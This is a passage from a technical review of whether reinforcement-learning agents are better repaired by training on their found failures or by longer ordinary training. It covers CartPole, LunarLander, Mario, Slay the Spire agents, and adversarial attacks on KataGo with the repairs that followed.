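A decisive version of the VESPA experiment would start with well-trained policies that have confirmed but rare violations and with trees small enough for the verifier to finish all 200 steps. The control group would continue the original training in one uninterrupted run, with the same reward, episode length and critic. The targeted group would differ only in its starting states. The verifier would be used to check both groups' final policies, but not to select them during training. Each group would need many more than 12 original training runs.

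This control should be run at two or more training lengths. One would match the targeted group's training steps, and the other would add as many steps as the computer could have simulated while the verifier was finding violations. In CartPole, the longer control might need more than 70 million additional steps.

A third group should use uniform restarts, to separate the benefit of knowing where the policy fails from the benefit of starting partway through an episode. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, say that only a simulator allows resets to a chosen state. The results would therefore apply to agents that train in simulation, but not directly to a robot that learns while it works.

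The final tests should count actual falls from ordinary and held-out starts as well as verified steps, since a policy can become easier to verify without falling less often. They should also measure return over the full 500 steps. The case for targeted starts would be strong if they removed violations that remained after the longer control run, without the loss of return seen in König and colleagues' CartPole runs. If the longer control run removed the same violations, developers who do not need a proof could skip the search.

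## Experiments that test a policy and retrain it on the failures found

König and colleagues changed little besides the starting states, so their result is fairly easy to interpret. Most repair methods change several things at once, such as the training data, the reward and the learning rule, and studies of them often compare the repaired agent only with the original. An improvement shows that the repair worked, but continuing ordinary training might have worked as well. Only two of the studies below include agents that continued with ordinary training alone.

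### Practice on games the agent should have won

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, searched for bugs in agents that play LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land on its legs. Their test compares two versions of the game, one of which has lower ground and so gives the agent more time to land. The agent plays each version ten times, with the same random disturbances in both. If it wins fewer of the easier games than of the harder ones, the program records a bug. The test checks a k-safety property, a rule that can be checked only by comparing k runs, in this case 20.

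If an agent crashes on the lower ground but lands on the higher ground, landing on the lower ground was probably possible too. A crash alone would not be evidence of that. The recorded starts are therefore likely to be useful for practice. The test finds no bugs in an agent that crashes in every game, because that agent does equally badly on both versions.

Christakis and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary PPO and ten with a modified version called guided training. After every five rounds of data collection, guided training tests the current policy and adds the starting states of any new bugs to a pool. Some later episodes start from this pool and the rest from ordinary random states. Recent bugs are picked more often, but older ones are still included so the agent does not forget how to handle them. The chance of starting from the pool grows during training, because an agent has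 to learn the basics of landing before it can benefit from practicing the situations where it still fails.

From each run, the researchers report the version with the fewest bugs and the version with the highest reward. Averaging their published values over the ten runs gives:

| Version chosen from each run | Ordinary: bugs | Guided: bugs | Ordinary: reward | Guided: reward | Runs with fewer bugs (guided / ordinary) |
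|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest bugs | 16.7 | 10.9 | 177 | 193 | 8 / 0 |
| Highest reward | 22.7 | 18.4 | 207 | 229 | 7 / 3 |

Among the versions with the fewest bugs, guided training did better in eight runs and tied in two. If guided training made no difference, the same method would win all eight untied comparisons less than 1% of the time. The result is weaker for the versions with the highest reward, where the split was 7 to 3. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 34% of the time.

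The table also shows that the choice of version matters. In the ordinary runs, choosing the version with the fewest bugs instead of the highest reward lowered the average bug count from 22.7 to 16.7. This was slightly better than guided training with versions chosen by reward, but it also lowered reward considerably. Part of the drop in bugs is probably luck. Still, developers with a good test can reduce failures by using it to choose among saved versions, even if they never train on the failures it finds.

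Christakis and colleagues do not say how long each group trained, so their training budgets may have differed. Even if the agents learned from the same number of steps, guided training needed more simulation because every test takes 20 games. A testing phase with 100 tests would add 2,000 games. The researchers also do not describe a held-out set of bugs.

Guided training gave the agents more varied starts as well as harder ones, so a group with additional random starts might have gained as much. The highest reward was greater with guided training in nine of the ten runs, which suggests that the agents became better at landing in general. The study also trained new agents instead of repairing finished ones, so it supports adding failures to training from early on but gives only indirect evidence about what to do with an agent that has already trained for a long time.

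### Repair with examples of successful play

In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) started both repair and extended training from the same trained agent. They report results for two levels of Super Mario Bros. and a maze with lava. The agents learned with a variant of DQN, which stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly.

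To find failures, the researchers start the agent at boundary states along a successful route, as in the group's 2022 study, and let it play for a limited number of steps. They make one percent of its actions random to check whether a small slip leads to death.

The repair also needs examples of safe play, which come from fuzzing. A program inserts, removes and recombines actions from the successful route over 50 generations of 100 runs each. It favors runs that earn a high reward or reach new parts of the level, and saves the successful ones as demonstrations. For each failed test, it then selects the demonstrated steps taken nearby.

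The agent learns from these steps in two stages. In the first, it learns only from stored steps, without playing, and the share that comes from the demonstrations rises slowly from zero to half to protect what the agent already knows. In the second, it plays 5,000 episodes from the ordinary start and keeps learning from both its own steps and the demonstrations. An extra term in the training objective pushes the agent to rate the demonstrated actions above the alternatives. Tappler and colleagues use their knowledge of the failures to choose training examples, whereas VESPA uses it to choose starting states.

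They matched the number of episodes, including those used for fuzzing:

| | Original training | Fuzzing | Further training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended training | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Repair in two rounds | 15,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

This comparison is stricter than most, but it leaves out some of the time repair takes. Each round usually includes 200,000 learning updates before the agent plays its 5,000 episodes. Based on the running times Tappler and colleagues report, these updates would add about 8% to the time needed for extended training on Level 4. On Level 3, where the second round had 500,000 updates, they would add nearly 50%. The budget also omits the safety tests.

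Comparing the two methods by episodes instead of steps also favors repair on Level 3, because the agent in extended training kept dying early and got little experience from each episode.

### Results on two Mario levels and a maze

Level 3 has many pits, and the original agent never learned to play it well. Extended training improved neither its reward nor its safety. After the first round of repair, the agent passed nearly all the tests but still earned little reward, because it kept dying at a place the tests did not cover. Tappler and colleagues added demonstrations from around that place, gave imitation ten times as much weight and lengthened the first stage of learning. After the second round, the agent earned much more reward and still failed few tests.

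This shows that repair can succeed where extended training makes no progress, but the agent's problem was not a rare failure hidden by a high average. Demonstrations from anywhere in the level may have helped it just as much. In a separate experiment, new agents that learned from demonstrations of the whole level made good progress on Level 3, while those without demonstrations hardly advanced. Isolating the benefit of knowing where the agent fails would require a third group that continued training with demonstrations from random places.

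Level 4 is more relevant to the question of hidden failures, because the original agent already earned a high reward there. Extended training made it fail more of the safety tests on average, even though the reward included a penalty for dying. The first round of repair also made safety worse. It fixed most of the original agent's failures but caused failures on other tests. The second round removed most of these new failures. Only one test still failed, and it did so in three of the five runs.

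If the researchers had stopped after one round, they would have found that both methods did harm. Only repair used the first round's results to choose what the agent practiced in the second, so a fairer control might test the agent partway through extended training and keep the safest version.

In the maze experiment, too, repair reduced the agent's failures and extended training did not. The repaired agent failed 0.62% of its tests. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the text gives the original agent's failure rate as 16%, but the scale of the accompanying graph ends at about 3%. The correct figure may be 1.6%.

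In each environment, all five runs of each method started from the same original agent, so the results may not carry over to other agents. The tests that measured success were the same ones that had guided the repair, differing only in their random actions.

### Correcting a policy near its first mistake

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), changed an existing policy only around its mistakes. To find these mistakes with few tests, they used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how close the agent comes to a violation under different conditions. After each test, the program updates the model and next tests the conditions with the largest expected gain, taking into account the uncertainty of the model's predictions. Once it finds a failure, it excludes the surrounding conditions so that it can look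 for others.

For every failed run, the program identifies the first state in which the agent's choice breaks the safety rule. It trains a second, smaller-scale policy from the states before that point, with a penalty for violations. It then trains the original policy on the second policy's successful runs, using a modified PPO update that treats all actions in those runs as equally good. The researchers chose to correct the original policy rather than let the second one take over whenever the agent was in danger, because constant intervention could lower the agent's reward.

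They compared the corrected agents with new agents trained from scratch. One group of new agents received a penalty for violations. Another received the penalty and also trained on the failures that the search had found in the original agent. The following table gives the number of failures in searches of 200 tests:

| Task | Original agent | New agent with penalty | New agent with penalty and known failures | Corrected agent |
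|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 174 | 179 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 80 | 89 | 0 | 0 or 89 |
| BipedalWalker | 41 | 45 | 41 | 0 |
| LunarLander | 41 | 42 | 5 | 0 |

The corrected Pendulum agent has two values because the paper's text reports no remaining failures for any corrected agent, while its results table lists 89 for this one. A new search found no failures in the other three corrected agents. Searching again is more informative than retesting the old failures because it can also detect new ones.

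A penalty alone did not help the group without known failures. But these agents had not trained under all of the test conditions. In CartPole, for example, the search also varied the pole's weight and length and the strength of the push. Extended training under the original conditions would have had the same disadvantage. A fair control would be to continue training the original agent under randomly varied conditions. This would show whether it needs to train on its own failures or just on more varied physics.

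The known failures helped new agents in three tasks but not in BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses uneven ground. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta attribute this to a lack of targeted updates. Another possible reason is that the failures came from a different agent. Corsi and colleagues found that weak spots can differ greatly even among agents trained the same way.

The paper counts only the steps for the second policy and the correction, which range from 230,000 in CartPole to 2.82 million in BipedalWalker. Training a new agent on the known failures took between 1 million and 8 million steps, so correcting an existing agent took fewer steps than starting again. Developers who don't already have an agent would also have to count the original training. If that took as long as training a new agent with a penalty, the totals would be about 1.13 million steps for CartPole and 10.3 million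 for BipedalWalker, more than for the new agents trained on known failures.

### Repeating a repair until a proof succeeds

Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, repaired agents that land a simulated rocket on a moving barge. They set two rules, one for each direction of tilt. When the rocket leans between 6 and 20 degrees to one side and is still turning that way, the agent must use its main engine or side thrusters to counter the tilt.

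The verifier examines one decision at a time and calculates exactly which inputs lead the neural network to break a rule. These inputs form regions with flat sides. The repair program runs an episode starting from each corner of these regions, with a penalty of 30 points for every action that breaks a rule. The agent learns from both these episodes and stored experience from its original training. The verifier then checks the agent again, and the process repeats until no unsafe region remains and the average reward is at most 20% below its original level.

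Yang and colleagues repaired three agents five times each. All 15 repairs ended with a proof that the agent followed both rules, and they took two to six rounds and 5 to 44 minutes. The average reward rose in 11 cases, and the largest drop was 16.5%. The process stops only when it has a proof, so the informative result is that every repair finished, and finished quickly.

The proof covers only individual decisions, so a rocket that always counters a tilt might still crash for another reason. The researchers did not report whether the repaired agents crashed less often.

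The experiment had no comparison group that continued ordinary training. The original agents had trained for only 1,000 episodes, so more training alone might have eliminated some of their mistakes. The repair also combined new starting states with a new penalty, and no group received only the penalty, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Learning from the records of a safety test

Searching for failures produces a lot of data that developers can train on without running the simulator again. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes Delta, a system that uses this data. Delta first uses fuzz testing to look for crashes and records everything the agent does, including its successes. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, on these records alone. Both agents play from the same starting states, and whenever the challenger earns more reward, Delta reports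 that the original agent could have done better.

In five simulated control tasks, Delta found an average of 2,518 such cases per task, so the test records contained enough information to improve on the original agent's performance in many situations. Using the same runs for testing and training could reduce the searching needed for a repair.

The number of cases does not measure safety, because Delta counts any advantage in reward, however small, and in most tasks an agent can earn a little more without avoiding an accident. The number also does not show that the challenger is better overall. The challenger could earn one point more than the original agent from half of the starts and 100 points less from the rest, and Delta would still report thousands of cases. To compare this approach with extended training, researchers would have to give the original agent more ordinary practice and then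 count crashes for both agents in a new search.

### Repairs that cause new failures

Repairing the rocket agent sometimes did damage, as the first round of repair had on Mario's Level 4. Yang and colleagues found that correcting the agent's response to a tilt on one side sometimes made it break the rule for the other side. They suggest this happened because the two rules apply to neighboring sets of states but require opposite actions. Their repairs of 11 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which had learned from labeled examples, caused no such conflicts. The rules for those networks applied to situations that were far apart.

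Training only on failures also risks producing a policy that can escape from a few dangerous situations but fails in others. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta tested the second policies, which had been trained this way. In BipedalWalker, the search found 145 failures in the second policy, compared with 41 in the original agent. In Pendulum, it found 102, compared with 80.

Several methods try to limit the damage by keeping old failures in the training program. Tappler and colleagues add the failures from each new test to the earlier ones, and Christakis and colleagues keep older bugs in their pool. Boetius and Leue explain why this can be necessary. Their method uses a safety critic, a network that predicts how close a run will come to breaking a constraint. If $c(s)$ is the safety margin in state $s$, the critic estimates the smallest margin along the run,

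$$V(s_0) = \min_{t}\, c(s_t).$$

In CartPole, for example, the margin could be 12 degrees minus the pole's lean. A run in which the pole's largest lean is 9 degrees has a value of 3, and one in which it is 14 degrees has a value of −2. Evaluating the critic takes much less compute than simulating a run for every small change to the policy.

The repair first trains the critic to give negative values to all starting states known to lead to failure. It then changes the policy to earn as much reward as possible, subject to the critic predicting that those states are safe. Because the critic can be wrong, the program has to check the states in the simulator and repeat both steps if any still lead to failure.

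The process can also return to an earlier unsafe policy. After the first change, the critic learns about the new policy's failures and may forget those of the original. The original policy then looks safe again, and since it earned a high reward, the next step may restore it. Boetius and Leue propose keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this. If a complete verifier finds no more failures, the final policy is safe, but the process is not guaranteed to reach that point. Boetius and Leue left experiments for later work, so their method does not yet provide evidence for or against repair.

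Extended training can cause new failures too, as it did on Level 4. A repair program usually tests the agent after each round, so developers can respond to any failures they find. Ordinary training doesn't include these tests unless developers add them.

### Which results bear on extended training

Tappler and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they continued training the same agent in both groups and counted the episodes used for fuzzing. Their results favor repair, but the repaired agents also received demonstrations, which could explain much of the advantage. Christakis and colleagues' results favor training on failures from early on, though the training budgets are uncertain. The experiments with Bayesian optimization and reachability analysis show that repair can remove nearly all the failures that a search or a verifier can find, but they don't show whether further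 training of the original agents would have done the same without repair.

Adding the missing control would not require much computation. For the agents that Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta corrected, it would take between 230,000 and 2.82 million more training steps per run, plus the 200 episodes of the search. For the rocket agents, it would take at most 44 minutes of further training per repair, followed by the same verification.

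## Longer training and targeted practice in a long card game

The failures in Chen and Xie's experiments are lost games, not safety violations. Their agents play Slay the Spire 2, in which a player fights through three acts while adding cards to a deck, and starts over after dying once. The experiments are still relevant to rare safety failures because most losses come in late boss fights that a learning agent seldom reaches. The researchers also fixed the design of most experiments in advance, including the test games and the rule for choosing the final policy, which left them little room to pick favorable results.

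A winning game takes several hundred decisions. The player chooses one of five characters, each with its own cards, and a difficulty from Ascension 0 to Ascension 10. At Ascension 10, the game ends with two boss fights in a row. The researchers' best policy wins about 16% of its games at that difficulty.

### Restarting a game by replaying it

The training program runs the game's own code without graphics. After replaying a game to a restart state, it compares the agent's observation with a stored fingerprint of the original. In a final calibration run, all 3,765 restarts matched. The check does not cover hidden variables, so an error there would show up only if it changed a later observation.

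During training, each simulator process saves states in 12 kinds of situation. These are the start of each act and the first decision of a normal fight, a harder "elite" fight and a boss fight in each act. It keeps the 16 most recent states of each kind. About half of training episodes begin from these saved states and the rest from the ordinary start.

To direct the restarts, the program counts where the agent loses complete games. A loss in a fight adds 0.65 to the count for that kind of fight and 0.35 to the count for the start of the act, since poor card choices earlier in the act may have caused it. A loss outside a fight adds 1 to the start of the act. Every ten training updates, the program halves the old counts and adds the new ones. If $L(s)$ is the count for situation $s$, the probability of restarting there is

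$$p(s) = \frac{L(s)/\sum_j L(j) + 0.02}{1.24}.$$

A situation with 59% of the recent losses gets about 49% of the restarts, and one with none still gets 1.6%. The losses come from games the agent plays in training anyway, so this method needs no separate search.

Within each situation, the program more often picks saved states with an uncertain outcome. A state has a weight of 1.1 if the agent loses half of its restarts from there. The weight falls toward 0.1 if the agent nearly always wins or nearly always loses, so the agent spends little of its training on hopeless positions.

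### How loss counts can point to the wrong stage

Chen and Xie illustrate a weakness of this rule with a two-stage game. The agent passes the first stage with probability $p_1 = 0.6$ and the second with probability $p_2 = 0.5$, so it wins $p_1p_2 = 30\%$ of its games. Out of 100 games, it loses 40 in the first stage and 30 in the second. A rule based on loss counts therefore assigns more practice to the first stage.

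But the second stage is the better place to improve. Raising $p_1$ to 0.7 would increase the win rate to 35%, while raising $p_2$ to 0.6 would increase it to 36%. For small improvements, the benefit is

$$\frac{\partial (p_1p_2)}{\partial p_1} = p_2 = 0.5, \qquad \frac{\partial (p_1p_2)}{\partial p_2} = p_1 = 0.6,$$

so the same improvement is worth more at the stage with the lower success rate. Loss counts hide this because the agent reaches the second stage in only 60 of the 100 games. With $p_2 = 0.5$, they point to the wrong stage whenever $p_1$ is between 1/2 and 2/3.

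Dividing each count by the number of visits would correct the error in this example, since the agent loses 40% of its attempts at the first stage and 50% at the second. The researchers' rule does not make this adjustment. Loss rates would still not always identify the best place to practice, because an hour of training may improve one stage much more than another.

### Eighteen runs from scratch

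To test whether the rule helps, the researchers trained new agents for two characters, Regent and Silent, at the lowest difficulty. They compared ordinary starts, failure-directed restarts and uniform restarts. The uniform restarts separate the benefit of starting midway through a game from the benefit of knowing where the agent loses. They ran each method three times per character, using the same three sets of random initial weights for every method. Each run used about 50 million optimizer samples.

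The researchers found an error in the restart program while checking it. They corrected it, discarded 59 million samples and repeated all 18 runs. Each final policy then played the same 1,024 test games:

| Character and initial weights | Ordinary starts: wins | Uniform restarts: wins | Failure-directed restarts: wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regent 1 | 74 | 54 | 99 |
| Regent 2 | 60 | 54 | 94 |
| Regent 3 | 80 | 106 | 131 |
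| **Regent average** | **6.97%** | **6.97%** | **10.55%** |
| Silent 1 | 114 | 72 | 86 |
| Silent 2 | 28 | 53 | 40 |
| Silent 3 | 29 | 35 | 46 |
| **Silent average** | **5.57%** | **5.21%** | **5.60%** |

Failure-directed restarts gave Regent the most wins in all three comparisons. Uniform restarts had the same average as ordinary starts, so starting midway does not by itself explain the gain. For Silent, the choice of method had no clear effect and mattered much less than the initial weights.

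The failure-directed runs won all three comparisons, but that would happen about one time in eight even if failure-directed and uniform restarts were equally good. A paired t-test gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 6 percentage points for Regent's advantage over uniform restarts, but three pairs are too few to check the test's assumptions.

Budgets also differed once replay is included. These are the totals over the six runs of each method, in millions of decisions:

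| | Ordinary starts | Uniform restarts | Failure-directed restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer samples | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Replayed steps | 0 | 150 | 135 |

Failure-directed restarts required less replay than uniform ones, so extra simulation cannot explain their advantage over uniform restarts. The comparison with ordinary starts is less strict because the experiment did not include a control matched on simulator steps, which would have trained for about 72 million samples per run instead of 50 million. Replay is fast, however. The recorded training time was only 18% longer with failure-directed restarts than with ordinary starts, although the runs used different hardware.

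Compared with uniform restarts, the failure-directed runs spent more time at the starts of acts and on the first two acts' bosses, and less on the third act's normal and elite fights, so they did not simply practice the end of the game more. The final boss received 8.5% of Regent's restarts, compared with 7.2% under uniform allocation, and 5.9% of Silent's, compared with 6.4%. These differences are too small, and the runs too few, to explain why only Regent benefited.

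An earlier pilot is closer to a repair because it continued training an existing Regent policy, which had won 140 of 200 test games. After about two million more decisions, the average was 138 wins with ordinary starts, 137 with uniform restarts and 141 with failure-directed restarts. Each method had three short runs, all from the same policy, so these differences are too small to favor any method.

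### More practice on the last boss

At the highest difficulty, the second final boss seemed an obvious target for practice. In 400 games with the original Ironclad policy, the agent reached the first final boss 63% of the time. It won 64% of those fights and 32% of its fights against the second boss. By the same calculation as in the two-stage example, a gain of five percentage points against the second boss would add about two points to the overall win rate, twice as much as the same gain at either earlier step.

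Chen and Xie therefore trained Ironclad and Regent policies with restarts at the second boss. They varied the character's starting health, repeated each fight four times and added a reward for its outcome. The control had the same number of updates, about 39 million samples, without the extra practice. Out of 1,024 test games, Ironclad won 141 with the extra practice and 138 without it. Regent won 102 with it and 138 without it, a difference too large to attribute to luck in the test games.

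Concentrating practice on one fight did worse than spreading it over the game. The control already used failure-directed restarts across all 12 situations, so this is not a comparison with ordinary starts. The extra reward and the repetition may also have contributed to Regent's decline.

Many of the practiced fights may have come too late in the game to help, because practice at the second boss cannot teach an agent to choose different cards two acts earlier. The researchers examined 125 losses against the final bosses and replayed the third act 12 times for each, with new decisions throughout. In 90 of the 125 cases, none of the replays won. For 72 of these, replaying only the boss fights with the same random events also produced no wins. Their explanation is that the agent had built decks in the first two acts that could not beat both bosses.

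Better play could still have won some of the games the agents lost. The researchers let Spire Mentor, a program that simulates thousands of possible continuations before each move, take over at the first final boss. From the same positions, it won 66 Ironclad games to the agents' 51 and 72 Regent games to their 61.

They then tried to repair the policies by training them to imitate the program's choices in these fights, but the policies got worse. From the same kind of starting positions, the retrained policies won 60 and 62 games, compared with 74 each for the originals. Retraining changed the agents' preferred move in 31% of decisions for Ironclad and 41% for Regent, but agreement with the search program rose by only about five percentage points, so most of the changes did not bring the agents closer to the program's choices. Tappler and colleagues' demonstrations helped their Mario agent,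 so the value of examples seems to depend on whether the agent can learn the pattern behind them.

### Longer training and its limits

Several attempts to improve the policies with further training looked successful at first. After five million more samples, Regent's wins rose from 118 to 148 of 1,024 games, but on 2,048 new games the new policy won 252 and the original 251. After 39 million more samples, Ironclad won 138 games to the original's 99, but on 2,048 new games its lead shrank to 21, with 268 wins to 247.

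Only much longer runs produced gains that held up. The following win rates are all from the highest difficulty, and the first three rows use the new games:

| Additional samples | Character | Before | After | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | Regent | 12.3% | 12.3% | No |
| 39 million | Ironclad | 12.1% | 13.1% | No |
| 39 million | Regent | 13.0% | 14.9% | No |
| 118 million | Ironclad | 12.4% | 15.6% | Yes |
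| 118 million | Defect | 3.0% | 8.1% | Yes |
| 201 million | Defect | 3.0% | 7.8% | Yes |
| 201 million | Silent | 1.6% | 3.0% | Borderline |
| 201 million | Necrobinder | 1.3% | 2.0% | No |
| Another 201 million | Defect | 8.0% | 8.6% | No |

In the 201-million-sample run, Defect's wins rose from 31 to 80 of 1,024 games. A second round of the same length, starting from the improved policy, brought no clear further gain. The resulting policy won 88 games on a new test set, compared with 82 for the policy it started from. The 95% interval for the difference is about −1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, so a modest improvement is still possible.

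All of these runs used failure-directed restarts, and no group received the same additional samples from ordinary starts alone, so the results are not evidence for extended training in the strict sense. For Defect, Silent and Necrobinder, the new training was also entirely at the highest difficulty, whereas most of their earlier training had been at lower ones. Much of Defect's improvement may therefore have come from practicing at that difficulty.

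Ironclad had already trained this way, so its later gain is better evidence that continuing the same procedure can help. The 118 million samples added only about 7% to its earlier training. A second, independent run of that length won 330 of 2,048 games, compared with 313 for the first run and 234 for the original policy. Longer training would have looked ineffective if the experiment had ended with the 39-million-sample run, which used the same procedure.

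However, the additional training led to fewer wins at the lowest difficulty, Ascension 0. Ironclad's wins fell from 479 to 460 of 512 after the 118-million-sample run, and Necrobinder's fell from 372 to 345 after the 201-million-sample run. This may be because the policies play much the same way at every difficulty, so training for one is likely to affect play at another. When the researchers changed the difficulty input to the original Ironclad policy from Ascension 10 to Ascension 0, its estimated chance of winning rose from 16% to 80%, but its preferred action changed in only 5.9% of decisions.

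### Removing targeted practice from a stronger agent

*AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing control for a much stronger agent on later versions of the same game. During training, about half of the simulators play complete games, and the rest practice individual fights or the two final bosses in sequence. For practice, the program directly loads a deck, items and health saved from the agent's own games, without replaying the game, and draws new random events.

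For the final bosses, the program samples positions mostly in proportion to $[\hat p(1-\hat p)]^3$, where $\hat p$ is the agent's estimated chance of winning. This makes a position with a 50% chance about 21 times as likely to be drawn as one with a 10% or 90% chance. Most draws also exclude the 15% of positions with the lowest estimates.

After 600 million decisions of training with one character, the researchers trained one copy of the policy with this practice and another on complete games only. By 740 million decisions, the copy with practice won 57.3% of 1,000 test games and the copy without it won 58.1%. The 95% interval for the difference (without practice minus with practice) runs from −3.0 to 4.6 percentage points. The policy had won only 34% of its games in routine tests just before the split, so training on complete games alone was enough for a large improvement.

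The comparison has one run per group. The groups started from a shared policy that had already benefited from any earlier practice, so the comparison applies only to the later phase of training. The researchers halved the learning rate at the split and again during the continuation. With other characters, their largest gains had followed similar cuts combined with larger batches, so the amount of additional training may not explain all of the improvement.

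The practice may have added so little partly because the agent no longer needed help to reach the late fights. By the end of the comparison, both copies reached the third act in about 85% of their games. In the logistic model of a rare state, restarts help most when ordinary episodes seldom reach that state.

Longer training eventually stopped helping AlphaDefect too. Its win rate with the Defect character leveled off at 72–74% after about 4.6 billion decisions, and roughly two billion more did not raise it. During this time, a quarter of the simulators were used to practice individual fights. The final version of this policy still lost mainly to the last two bosses, which accounted for 69% of its losses in one test.

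Some of those losses were bad luck. When Chen and colleagues replayed, with new random events, the 241 positions that preceded the losses, the same policy won from 41% of them. A solver that knew the random events in advance won from 79%, but an agent without that knowledge could not be expected to do as well.

The policy also lost different games from one version to the next. Two versions fewer than 50 updates apart had different outcomes in 14% of test games, even when their average win rates were the same. The researchers trained a single network to imitate the combined choices of 16 versions. In one test, its win rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than that of the version it started from. No other change they tried after the plateau produced a lasting gain.

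## Go programs retrained on positions that self-play rarely reaches

AlphaDefect still lost about a quarter of its games at its plateau, so ordinary training kept exposing its weaknesses. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, is far stronger than any human but can lose a large group of stones that a beginner would save. This weakness seldom appears when KataGo plays against itself.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, and it searches possible continuations before it moves. The number of visits measures how much it searches. With more than 128 visits per move, its June 2022 network plays at a superhuman level.

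### A blind spot that self-play leaves alone

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

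The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It needed about one million training games, while KataGo had played 57 million.

In self-play, the same network controls both sides and learns to imitate the moves its search prefers and to predict the winner. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested to Wang and colleagues that programs like KataGo misjudge cyclic groups, whose stones form a closed loop, and that such groups are normally very rare. When one appears, both sides misjudge it in the same way, so the side that could capture it may never try. The game then ends with the group still on the board, which appears to confirm that it was safe.

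Self-play rewards winning, so neither side has a reason to create these positions on purpose. Wang and colleagues' attacker falls behind in the first few moves, and its plan loses to any opponent who defends the ring. KataGo would have to lose many games with this plan before learning that the plan works against its own play.

### Later checkpoints kept the weakness

Wang and colleagues tested their attacker against three KataGo networks from different stages of training, all playing without search. The attack that beat the June 2022 network also worked well against a much earlier one. The earlier network had learned from 1.23 billion training examples and the later one from 2.90 billion. If each game supplied about the same number of examples throughout, the later network had trained on roughly 33 million more games of self-play.

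The comparison is limited because the attacker had practiced against both networks, and because the later network was larger, not just trained for longer. Still, more than half of KataGo's games up to June 2022 were played after the earlier network was produced, and training on them did not remove the weakness.

The attack did not work well against a third network, which was taken from very early in training. A Go expert on the research team thought this network had not detected the trap. Like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the ring.

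Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tracked the weakness during two new self-play runs, neither of which included special practice positions. One run trained a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and the other trained a small network of KataGo's usual type. In both, the weakness appeared early and showed no sign of decreasing, and the programs became more vulnerable as they became stronger. However, the longer run used only 563 GPU-days (days of work on one V100 graphics processor), compared with about 21,700 for KataGo's June 2022 network.

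One theory was that KataGo was vulnerable because its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, could not handle large loops. The transformer had the same weakness, so self-play is a likely cause, though deep learning in general may also be responsible.

### A small share of special games

In mid-December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. He chose the positions by hand from the attacker's training and test games and added variations in which the same group had more or less room to survive. He wrote at the time that "we'll see if that tiny rate has any effect on learning them". The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other cyclic positions.

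The number of special games was small. KataGo's training data grew by about 266 million examples between the last network before the repair and the May 2023 network. At the average number of examples per game, that is about 5 million games, of which 0.08%, or about 4,000, were special games. The true number may be several times higher, depending on when the share of special games increased.

The old attacker stopped winning, but new attackers did not take long to train. They started from earlier attackers and practiced against the repaired networks:

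| KataGo network | Attacker's last training target | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | June 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, after 5 months | June 2022 network | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023, after 5 months | May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, after a year | December 2023 network (cyclic) | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, after a year | December 2023 network (gift) | 512 | 91% |
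| May 2024, after 17 months | December 2023 network (cyclic) | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024, after 17 months | December 2023 network (gift) | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024, after 17 months | May 2024 network (cyclic) | 4,096 | 75% |

The attacker won none of the 50 games in the second row, so its true win rate could still be as high as about 6%. However, KataGo used only 32 visits, which makes the improvement more impressive.

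The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. This attack works poorly when KataGo searches more. Wu found that older networks also misjudge these positions, so the cyclic repair probably did not create the problem.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both of the December attackers to KataGo's training, after which both attackers won almost no games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which makes KataGo build a larger, longer ring. This took 293 GPU-days on top of the earlier attackers' training, less than 1% of the computation used for the May 2024 network. The new attacker also beat older networks, so this form of the weakness existed before the repair, which failed to remove it.

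The May 2024 network is the newest one tested. KataGo began releasing larger networks that month, and the results do not show how vulnerable those are.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

The repair's success was limited, possibly because KataGo practiced on too few kinds of attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore started again from the June 2022 network. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

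In each of the nine rounds, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was practicing on, at 256 visits. It also continued to beat the earlier attackers, probably in part because its training data still included games from all previous rounds.

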